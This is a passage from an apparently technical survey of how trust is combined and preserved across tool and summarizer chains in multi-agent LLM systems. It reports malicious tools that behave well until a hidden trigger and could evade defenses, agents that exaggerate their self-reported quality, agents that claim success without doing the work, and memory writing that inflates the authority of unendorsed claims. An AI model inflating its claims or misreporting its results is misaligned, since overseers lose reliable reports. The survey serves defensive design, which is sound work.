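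The starting value of 0.50 is low for ordinary software. Under the product rule, a chain of three untested components would have a trust of only 0.125. If similar extractors usually work 90% of the time, the designer can start the count at nine good results and one bad one, in place of the added 1 and 2.

### Truth discovery

Beta reputation needs somebody to check which results were good. Truth discovery tries to avoid this by estimating the reliability of sources and the truth of claims together. It treats a source as reliable if its claims are probably true, and a claim as probably true if reliable sources make it. It starts by rating all sources as equally reliable, then alternates between updating its estimates for the claims and for the sources.

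Suppose websites A and B agree on the temperature limits of three pumps, and website C gives different figures for all three. For a fourth pump, A gives 90 °C, C gives 80 °C and B gives nothing, so a vote would be tied. In a simple version of truth discovery, a claim's score is the total trust of the sites that make it, divided by the total trust of all the sites that list that pump. A site's trust is the average score of its claims. Over four rounds, the score of A's figure for the fourth pump rises from 0.50 to 0.63, 0.74 and 0.82, because A was in the majority on the other three pumps.

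The score keeps rising toward 1 without new evidence, so it can rank the two figures but isn't a probability. If B copied its list from A, the majority was a single site.

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, was an early system of this kind for conflicting facts on websites. It reduced the effect of agreement by a fixed factor because sites copy from each other. Knowledge-Based Trust, which Google researchers published in 2015, addressed a problem closer to that of derivation chains. It estimated separately whether a page contained a false claim and whether the extraction software had misread the page, so that extraction errors would not lower an accurate website's score.

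Other researchers built methods to detect which sites copy from which. In 2024, Hwang and colleagues applied truth discovery to language models with a system called RA-RAG. It estimates each source's reliability without an answer key by comparing different sources' answers to a set of questions, then takes a weighted vote among the most reliable sources.

### SAUP: learning which steps matter

A track record gives the same value to every run of the same chain. Some methods also use signs from the run itself, such as how close the model came to choosing different words. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine these signs across all of an agent's steps:

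1. For each step, the software takes the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its reasoning and its chosen action. Lower average probabilities mean higher uncertainty, U.
2. A small language model measures two distances in meaning. One is between the question and the agent's work so far, and the other is between the agent's action and what came back from the tool.
3. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen condition from a series of measurements, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off course. This gives the step's weight, W. The researchers trained it on runs that people had labeled by hand.
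4. The software squares each product W × U, averages the squares over all the steps and takes the square root.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all from 2024, using three sets of questions. HotpotQA requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, MMLU contains exam questions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need unstated intermediate steps. The agents could search Wikipedia or Google. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, averaged over the three models. Random uncertainty scores would give 0.5.

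| Method | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, last step only | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.607 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.645 |
| All steps, weighted directly by distance | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.790 |
| All steps, learned weights | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.793 |

The other methods that looked only at the last step, including asking the model whether its answer was true, also did worse on average than the learned weights. Most of the gain came from including the earlier steps and the distances. Learning the weights added at most 0.014 to these averages, although it was the only part that needed hand-labeled runs. In two of the nine combinations of model and question set, a version with hand-set weights did better than the learned weights.

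SAUP needs labeled runs from similar tasks and the model's token probabilities. It produces a score for ranking answers, so a designer can't multiply that score by the datasheet's 0.98. Like the other averages, it has no built-in penalty for length.

### UProp: uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

Suppose an agent searches for the pump's datasheet. In half of its runs it opens the right one and answers yes, and in the other half it opens one for a similar pump and answers no. Its confidence in the final step is high in every run, but the answer depends on which datasheet it happened to open.

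Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split a step's uncertainty to account for this. If yₜ is the decision at step t and x is the task, then:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ ; y₁ … yₜ₋₁ | x)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a decision is. The middle term is the step's own uncertainty once the earlier decisions are fixed. The last term is the inherited part, which is the information the earlier decisions carry about this one. In the datasheet example, the final step has no uncertainty of its own and inherits one bit.

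UProp estimates inherited uncertainty by sampling, because calculating it exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken. At each step, it samples ten possible decisions and picks one at random to continue with, and it repeats the whole run ten times. It bases the estimate on how much the sampled alternatives at earlier steps differed in wording from the one it picked.

This shortcut assumes that similar decisions lead to similar continuations. It doesn't check whether the alternatives would have changed the answer, so two differently worded searches that both find the right datasheet still add uncertainty.

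Duan and colleagues tested five models on Linux tasks and on StrategyQA. They compared UProp with seven methods designed for single answers, averaging each method's scores over the steps of the same runs. On the measure used in the SAUP table, UProp averaged 0.771 on the Linux tasks, and the best of the seven averaged 0.748. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the Linux scores by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model.

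The comparison did not include SAUP. SAUP's StrategyQA scores are higher, but the two teams used different models and settings, so the scores don't show which method is better.

UProp needs no labels or training, but it needs token probabilities and about 500 sampled model responses for a five-step task. The agent must also be able to repeat its actions safely, so UProp can't be used when each of ten runs would place a real pump order.

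### Asking the model for its confidence

Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that both methods are impractical for agents that reach a commercial model through a restricted interface. Most such interfaces don't provide token probabilities, repeated sampling is slow and expensive, and companies often lack labeled runs. The remaining option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

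Matsnev has the agent give one number for its confidence in its chosen action and another for how incomplete the user's request is. An agent that doesn't know which pump the engineer means can then ask, instead of just reporting low confidence. On household tasks where half of the requests lacked necessary details, using two numbers instead of a single confidence number raised a combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise by 73%.

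Stated confidence is often too high, and the error varies with the kind of case. *READY or Not* (2026) compares agents' stated confidence with their success on medical cases. When the verdict was "yes", the agents succeeded 86% of the time and their average confidence was 0.89. When the verdict was that the case was medically ambiguous, they succeeded only 34% of the time, but their average confidence was still 0.80.

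Multiplying these confidence scores across steps makes the error worse. For two independent steps of the ambiguous kind, the product of their stated confidences is 0.64, but the product of their actual success rates is 0.11. The designer can correct each kind of case separately, but only after checking enough examples of each. Confidence still had some value within each kind, since successful cases tended to get somewhat higher scores than failures.

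None of these measures can detect a wrong figure returned by a tool when the model has no reason to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues found that most methods that use uncertainty to control tool use help decide whether to call a tool, but not how to handle errors in its output.

### Learning which peers to rely on

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn whom to trust by reading earlier exchanges. In the main tests, the model saw five past questions with the answers of four peer models, then a new question with the same peers' answers. The history didn't include an answer key, so the model had to work out which peers had been right.

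Small models that read the history and the new question together mostly ignored the history. When the researchers made the reliable peer wrong and the unreliable one right on the last question, accuracy usually changed little. They therefore had the model first read only the history and write a profile of its peers, then answer the new question using the profile in place of the history. The researchers also trained two small models with a reward for naming the most reliable peer. Larger models used the method without training, which requires access only to their text output.

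In the adversarial tests, one peer was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model, answered 86% of general-knowledge questions correctly alone, 84% when it saw the peers' answers without history, and 97% with the profile. When the peers' abilities differed naturally, the gains were smaller and some models got slightly worse. The test sets had only 90 and 40 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

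The researchers then had the trusted peer give wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 97% to 47%, far below its score when working alone. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 86% to 81%, but the profile had raised it by just one point.

Choosing better peers also doesn't guarantee better work. In *DecisionBench* (2026), where 11 agents could hand parts of long tasks to each other, giving them information about their peers made delegation more accurate but left the quality of the finished work mostly unchanged. On one group of tasks, the agents hardly delegated.

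### A clean record before a betrayal

A tool with 98 good results and no bad ones gets a beta reputation of 0.99. That is a fair forecast if the tool keeps behaving the same way on the same kind of job. Even then, a tool that fails 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of producing 98 good results in a row.

A malicious tool can behave well until the stakes are high. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales. One remedy they describe is to give results from valuable transactions more weight, so that a hundred trivial successes aren't enough to justify trust in an expensive purchase.

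The system can also forget old results gradually by multiplying the existing counts by a factor below 1 each time a new result arrives. The table shows what happens to the tool with 98 good results.

| What happens next | Every result counts equally | Forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| One failure | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Five failures in a row | 0.94 | 0.58 |

This faster reaction limits how much evidence can build up, as ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) show in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. With a factor of 0.9, the evidence can never amount to more than ten results, however long the record. (Their text puts it at about eight, but their formula gives ten.) Even a tool with a thousand good results therefore can't score above 0.92. Forgetting also lets a tool regain trust quickly. After the five failures, ten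 more good results would bring the score back to 0.80. No forgetting factor helps if the first failure is the harmful one.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, built TRUST-Bench, a benchmark of 1,970 episodes. In each episode, an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call. A malicious tool looks like its honest counterpart and does harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, one search tool does harm when the call exports data with cross-checking and citations switched off and also includes one of two particular settings. Each malicious case has a closely matched safe one.

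Three existing defenses accepted every malicious call. GPT-5.4, which judged the episodes without special training, accepted 22% of the malicious calls and rejected 80% of the safe ones.

Yan and colleagues' defense, VISTA-Guard, counts warning signs from the trial calls, such as mismatched identifiers, and lists the risky and protective settings in the final call. A language model trained on similar episodes then allows or blocks the final call. The best version accepted 4.2% of the malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of the safe ones. A version given only the final call rejected 89% of the safe ones, so the information from the trial calls mattered.

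VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of safe ones when the type of tool was new to it. Its score out of 100, which combines both kinds of error, fell from 84.2 on familiar tools to 56.9 on new ones.

The defense also depends on the malicious tool returning suspicious results during the trials. In the paper's most detailed example, two of the three trial calls revealed inconsistent data. A more careful attacker would return flawless results until the final call. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defense or agents that use a tool for longer.

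### Self-reported quality

New agents have no track record, so a system may rely on the quality they claim. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality enough to make the highest claims. Assigning tasks at random gave an average quality of 0.68. Always choosing the agent with the highest claim gave 0.55, because every task went to an exaggerator. Choosing by true quality gave 0.95.

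Trusting the claims did worse than random choice in ten of 36 variations, which differed in the number of agents, the share of dishonest agents and the degree of exaggeration. The claims could still be useful when few agents lied or the lies were small.

Prakash also tried three versions of Claude, and the weakest claimed the highest quality. On ten tasks, choosing models by their claims scored 8.90 out of 10 and choosing at random scored 9.30. Always choosing the best model also scored 9.30, so the test doesn't show that verified scores would have helped. In Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), routing by richer information about the agents scored 6.80 over 30 tasks and random choice scored 6.95, a difference that chance could easily explain.

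Prakash proposes labeling each score as claimed by the agent, observed by the system or measured by an outside party. Each score should also specify the skill it covers, because a model's programming skill may be verified while its summarizing skill is only claimed. A composition rule can use this information to exclude some scores, but someone still has to measure the agents' performance.

### Updates, rare components and faulty records

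A vendor can change a model without changing its name. Suppose the extractor converted 95 of 100 tables correctly, giving it a beta reputation of 0.94, and an update then makes it garble four tables in five. After 20 more checked tables, its reputation would still be about 0.82. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it would be about 0.33, much closer to the true success rate of 0.20. If the vendor announces updates, the designer can start a new count for each version. Otherwise, the designer can run the same test documents every week and reset the count when the results change.

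Rarely used components may never build up a useful record, as happened to the worst scraper in Raja's test. Estimating a reliability of 0.90 with a typical error of 0.02 takes about 225 checked results. Keeping separate figures for running text, tables, scans, forms and charts would take more than 1,100 for a single extractor. If the designer merges the categories to save work, an extractor's excellent record on running text will also raise the trust placed in its tables.

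The recorded successes may be wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes software that reruns a benchmark's own grader on the saved outputs to check whether it reproduces the scores. The software also checks for agents that passed without doing the work or claimed success when the outcome contradicts it, and repeats runs to see whether the scores are stable.

Reliability estimates also depend on how failures are assigned to components. Suppose a company checks only the final answers from path A and counts every wrong one as a failure of the datasheet, the extractor and the summarizer. If a failure in any component always makes the answer wrong, all three will get an estimated reliability of about 0.84, the same as the whole path. Multiplying the three estimates would then give 0.59 for a path that works 84% of the time.

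## Summarizers that drop the source record

Every composition rule starts from a provenance record, which lists the sources and steps behind a claim. Summarizers often return text without that record, or with a shorter and vaguer one. Losing or blurring the record during a step is called provenance loss.

### How a summary loses its sources

Suppose the datasheet gives the pump's limit as "90 °C for brief periods", and a forum user writes, "I think mine ran at 90 °C all winter." A summarizer could merge these into "The pump runs continuously at 90 °C" and cite both documents at the end of the paragraph. The engineer reading this can't tell that "continuously" came only from the forum, or that the forum user was unsure. If the assistant then saves the sentence to memory, the entry may name the summarizer as the source.

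Deep research systems, which send several agents to search the web and then write a long report, can also lose citations to the original sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that one such system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its own agents' notes instead of the web pages the notes were based on.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents condense past conversations into stored memories. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five adapted from existing memory software, with seven language models. Each of 350 conversations contained a claim that the user had never endorsed, such as a third party's report about the user. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of these claims were stored with more authority than their source justified, for example as facts the user had stated.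 The remaining combination stored none of the claims. On average, 26% of the claims reached memory, and about two-thirds of those had gained authority.

Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that merged similar lessons from an agent's earlier tasks. One version rebuilt each merged lesson from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of its support. Another bug counted the same support twice whenever the language model repeated an item's number while merging.

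*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for the general problem. A weakly supported claim passes through a tool or model and comes out looking well supported, without any new observation or valid inference.

### What each rule does with the shorter record

The forum claim about the pump passed through the page scraper and the summarizer. The table shows the claim's trust value with the full record and with a record that lists only the summarizer.

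| Rule | Full record | Only the summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.513 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.800 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.817 | 0.90 |

When only one component is left in the record, every rule for combining trust returns that component's value. Averages change least because they were already too high. A rule that reduces trust with distance from the source starts counting again from the summary, as though it were the source.

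A learned rule's result depends on how engineers measured the summarizer. If they compared its summaries with the texts it received, its track record is 0.90, and so is the forum claim's score. If they checked only whether the final claims were true, they also counted the errors of websites and scrapers against the summarizer. Suppose half of the claims came from datasheets and half from forums, and a broken path always produced a false claim. The summarizer's estimated reliability would then be about 0.68, the average of 0.838 and 0.513. Every claim would get 0.68, which is too low for the datasheets and too high for the forums. If the retriever later fetched more forum posts, 0.68 would also be wrong as an average, even though no component had changed.

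The error grows when several summaries share a source missing from their records. Suppose two summarizers that fail independently condense the same scraped forum post, and each record lists only its summarizer. Maurer's method would treat them as separate paths and give the claim 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.99. With the full record, it would give 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.56. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a version of this in research, which it calls "replication laundering". One AI system cites another's claim as earlier evidence, and the claim then looks replicated although nobody has run a new experiment.

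Integrity labels survive summarizing if ordinary program code attaches them, as in FIDES. But if an agent saves the summary's text to the company's memory without its label, a planner that treats everything there as trusted will also trust the forum claim in the next session.

### Cao and Dou's five-stage experiment

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) measures how claims change over five summaries in a row. It uses only claims labeled "not enough info" in FEVER, a collection of 185,445 statements for checking against Wikipedia. The label means that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

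At each stage, a fresh call to a language model received the previous output and wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next stage. The models received no new evidence, so they had nothing to verify the claims against. The experiment used five small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In one arrangement, the same model handled all five stages, and the published results combine the five models. In a mixed arrangement, each claim went through Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order. Every claim went through each chain three times with different random seeds.

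The researchers ran each arrangement in two versions. In the first, the models passed on only text. In the second, they also received a structured record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the claim and the record in separate fields.

Another model checked whether each output and the original claim implied each other. If they did, the output counted as equivalent. The table gives the percentage of equivalent outputs.

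| Stage | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed, text only | Mixed, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 68.9 | 97.3 | 90.3 | 100 |
| 3 | 65.8 | 97.1 | 79.3 | 100 |
| 4 | 64.0 | 97.0 | 41.6 | 95.8 |
| 5 | 62.7 | 97.0 | 31.3 | 95.7 |

By the end of the text-only chains with one model, 14.7% of outputs kept the claim but added to it, 11.4% contradicted it, 7.4% lost it and 3.9% kept only part of it. In the mixed chain, 28.9% had additions and 20.7% contradicted the original. Unsupported additions made up an average of 31% of an output with one model and 59% in the mixed chain. With records, they made up 2% to 3%.

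These figures measure whether the steps were sound, not whether the claims were true.

The version with records did far better, but the experiment doesn't show why. In the mixed chain, every output from the first three stages was equivalent to the original, so the models may have just copied the claim into its field. A separate field for the claim might have produced much of the benefit even without information about the source. Cao and Dou leave tests of the individual parts to future work. The task was also easier than most summarizing, because the summarizers received one short claim, with little to shorten and nothing to merge.

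### Why neither the product nor the minimum fits

A designer who had tested only the first stage might use that result to estimate how many claims would still be equivalent after five. When the same model ran every stage, 74.7% of claims were equivalent after the first. The product rule gives an estimate of 0.747⁵, or 23%, and the minimum rule gives 75%. The observed figure after five stages was 62.7%.

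The product is too low because most of the damage happened in the first stage. The first summary lowered the share of equivalent outputs by 25 percentage points, and the next four together lowered it by 12. The number of equivalent outputs after the second stage was 92% of the number after the first, and this stage-to-stage ratio had risen to 98% by the last stage. A claim that is awkward or invites elaboration probably changes immediately, while one that survives the first rewording tends to survive the next. The minimum is too high because it allows for no further damage after the first stage. If every summary had a 25% failure rate on its own, the Fréchet bounds on the share surviving all five would be 0% and 75%. The result is near the top of that range, as expected when the steps tend to fail on the same claims.

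Averaging over different models makes the product too low, as averaging over easy and hard tasks does. If one model preserves 95% of claims per stage and another 55%, with independent failures, they preserve an average of 75% of claims after one stage and 41% after five, but raising 75% to the fifth power predicts only 24%. The combined figures don't show how much of the gap comes from differences between models and how much from repeated failures on the same claims.

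In the mixed chain, both predictions are far too high. Qwen's first-stage figure of 93.5% gives 72% under the product rule and 94% under the minimum, but only 31.3% of claims were still equivalent at the end. Qwen's performance is a poor guide to Mistral's, and the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.3% to 41.6% at Mistral's stage. A designer would have to test every model on text from the model before it. Because the order never changed, the experiment can't show whether Mistral would have done as badly if it had gone first.

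### How long the records lasted

The models also had to copy the record correctly. An output passed only if its format was valid and its support status, source, evidence and history matched what the model should have passed on. When one model handled all five stages, the pass rates by stage were 90.5%, 84.3%, 91.9%, 93.6% and 91.5%.

Cao and Dou did not measure the share of records that stayed intact through all five stages. If the losses were independent, it would be about 60%, the product of the five rates. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds are 52% and 84%.

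In the mixed chain, Granite passed 99.9% of the time at the last stage, but Mistral passed only 64.6% of the time at the stage before, so at most 64.6% of the chains can have kept a complete record throughout. The test for each stage uses the record that the model received, so a model could pass by copying a source name that an earlier model had garbled.

### Qualifiers that disappear

A complete list of sources doesn't help if the summary misstates their findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned results about a particular group into general statements, past-tense findings into present-tense ones, or descriptions into recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the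 conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries.

The test counted even a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as broadening, and its newest models date from early 2025. Still, telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely.

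Newer models have a similar tendency. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the five main models raised the expressed certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In an initial test on whole documents, increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases for academic abstracts.

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly. For scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, much as in Cao and Dou's chains with one model. For radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had independently raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences still unaffected, the total after five would have been 67%. So the same model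 can lose qualifiers quickly in one kind of text and gradually in another, and assuming the same reliability at every step doesn't describe either pattern well.

Better instructions help somewhat. The share of news-style rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42% when the models were told to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty. In the remaining errors, certainty rose about as often as it fell. Changing the models' randomness setting is less dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the least random setting, but Belem and colleagues found more distorted certainty at that setting.

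Over long chains, a text's tone stops reflecting how confident the original was. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran texts through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3 Flash, each passing "the important parts" to the next. In a news article, the name of the city always survived, but hedges, quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps. In another test, ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain all had about the same moderate tone after 100 steps.

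Losing the source record matters because agents rely on tone. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that memory software rewrote hedged remarks as plain facts, and that agents then acted on the confident wording largely regardless of the source. Adding an "unverified" tag did not reliably stop them, but giving them a second, reliable source to check did.

### Citations that don't support the sentence

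Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors to individual agents in three deep research systems. They counted unsupported statements, missing or incomplete citations, and statements that relied on uncited material. Agents that summarized one document at a time made these errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences checked. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that wrote notes from several documents made them in 70.8%.

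Part of this difference may come from the models, since the note-writing agent used a small one. The automated checker also agreed with human reviewers only 76% of the time. But merging search results seems to be a large part of the problem. AI-Q's search component made mistakes in 3.8% of its excerpts from single documents and in 62.0% of the sentences summarizing all of a search's results.

A finished report can cite working, relevant links that don't support its claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations of 14 models. For the strongest models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The share of supported claims fell as the agents searched more, from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

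The method may exaggerate the failures because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with different figures. Support ranged from 78% to 94% in one, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality in the other. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the summarizer preserved the claim.

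### Keeping the record outside the model's text

A summarizer can't drop the source record if ordinary software keeps that record outside the summarizer. Using the W3C's PROV model, this software can describe a run in terms of entities such as documents and summaries, activities such as one run of the summarizer, and agents, which are the people or programs responsible. Standard relations connect these items, showing for example that the run "used" a forum post and "generated" a summary.

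In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended this model to cover prompts, model calls, responses and tool runs. Their software wraps each tool and model in code that saves its inputs and outputs. They demonstrated it on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer influences the next. A user could trace a bad decision back to the prompt and sensor data, and forward to the layers it affected. This was a preliminary test, and they did not measure how often the traces were complete.

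For the pump, such a log would record that the summarizer read both the datasheet and the forum post, but not which of them a sentence came from or whether either alone would have been enough. The cautious choice is still to assume that the sentence needed both, which can greatly understate how much trust it deserves. As Wang and colleagues explain, software can log that a run used a document, but someone always has to judge whether the document supports a sentence.

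A log also doesn't prevent later programs from discarding its fields. The developers of the memory system with the fixed list now run a test that compares the total support before and after merging, though the totals can match even when support has been attached to the wrong lesson. If the model leaves a lesson out of the merged entries, the software copies that lesson over word for word. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* recommends that every earlier stage preserve any field that a later stage uses for filtering or ranking.

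Even a small record of the source can help. Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that best supported each memory, then used ordinary code to turn the sender's role into a stored label. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the agent completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels. The label shows what a memory may authorize, not whether it is true. Because the model picks only one message per memory, the label can omit the second source of a merged claim.

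### Linking each claim and checking it again

The summarizer can preserve more than a list of documents by linking each sentence to the passages it draws on. If "tolerates 90 °C" and "continuously" had separate links, a composition rule could give the two claims different trust values.

Sending those passages onward also helps. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's final writer the original excerpts instead of another agent's notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. This is similar to Maurer's advice to pass on evidence instead of conclusions.

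Another program still has to open each linked passage and check that it supports the sentence, including any qualifiers. A perfect check of the forum claim against the original page would remove the risk from the scraper and the summarizer, but it would raise the product only from 0.513 to 0.60, because the forum user may still be wrong.

Such a check can't recover a lost link, and it needs a saved copy in case the page has changed. It also covers only the sentences the summarizer wrote. If the forum post ended with "but the seal failed in March" and the summarizer left that out, every sentence in the summary could still pass.

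### Signed records

Whoever controls an ordinary log can edit it. Wang and colleagues surveyed tracing systems and found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in the systems' descriptions. C2PA's signed histories offer such protection for media files. According to *AI Identity* (2026), they record the model that made or changed the file, its inputs and later edits.

Bondar (2026) proposed something similar for tool calls in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, a working draft for internet engineers that expired in September 2026. Each data source would sign its response together with the query, the time, a random number and the agent's identity. Software between the agent and its tools would reject responses without a valid signature and give them a trust value of zero. It would also keep a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so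 later edits would be visible.

Bondar acknowledges that this doesn't protect against inaccurate sources, faulty reasoning by the agent, or the loss of justification when a model interprets what it read. The manufacturer's signature would cover its response but not the summarizer's sentence about it, though an auditor could use the log to compare them. The forum probably wouldn't sign anything, so the agent would lose a source that is right 60% of the time.

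Signatures can also strengthen circular reporting. If an agent can write to a company wiki that signs its responses, the agent can later read back its own claim with a valid signature. Bondar suggests giving agents read-only access, sending their text through human or institutional review, or assigning zero trust when an agent reads something it wrote. As written, the zero-trust rule would not stop a second agent from accepting the first one's claim.

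### A low cap when the record is missing

When nobody can recover the record, the rule still needs a value. Raja's system, for instance, caps such chains at "weak".

If the cap is higher than the value a claim would get with a full record, losing the record will raise the claim's value. Under the product rule, a cap of 0.50 would be just low enough for the forum claim, whose value is 0.513. The same cap would reduce a datasheet claim that lost its record from 0.838 to 0.50. No cap can restore the difference between the two claims, and a lower cap reduces the value of claims from good sources even more.

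The software must also detect missing sources, but a record that lists only the summarizer has no obvious gap. A designer can require every chain to begin with a possible source of the claim, such as a web page, a sensor or a person, and apply the cap to any chain that begins with a summarizer. This rule would miss a record that omits only some of the sources. If the summarizer merged the datasheet and the forum post but the record lists only the datasheet, the chain looks complete and the product rule gives 0.838. Finding the omission would require comparing the record with a log of what the summarizer read.
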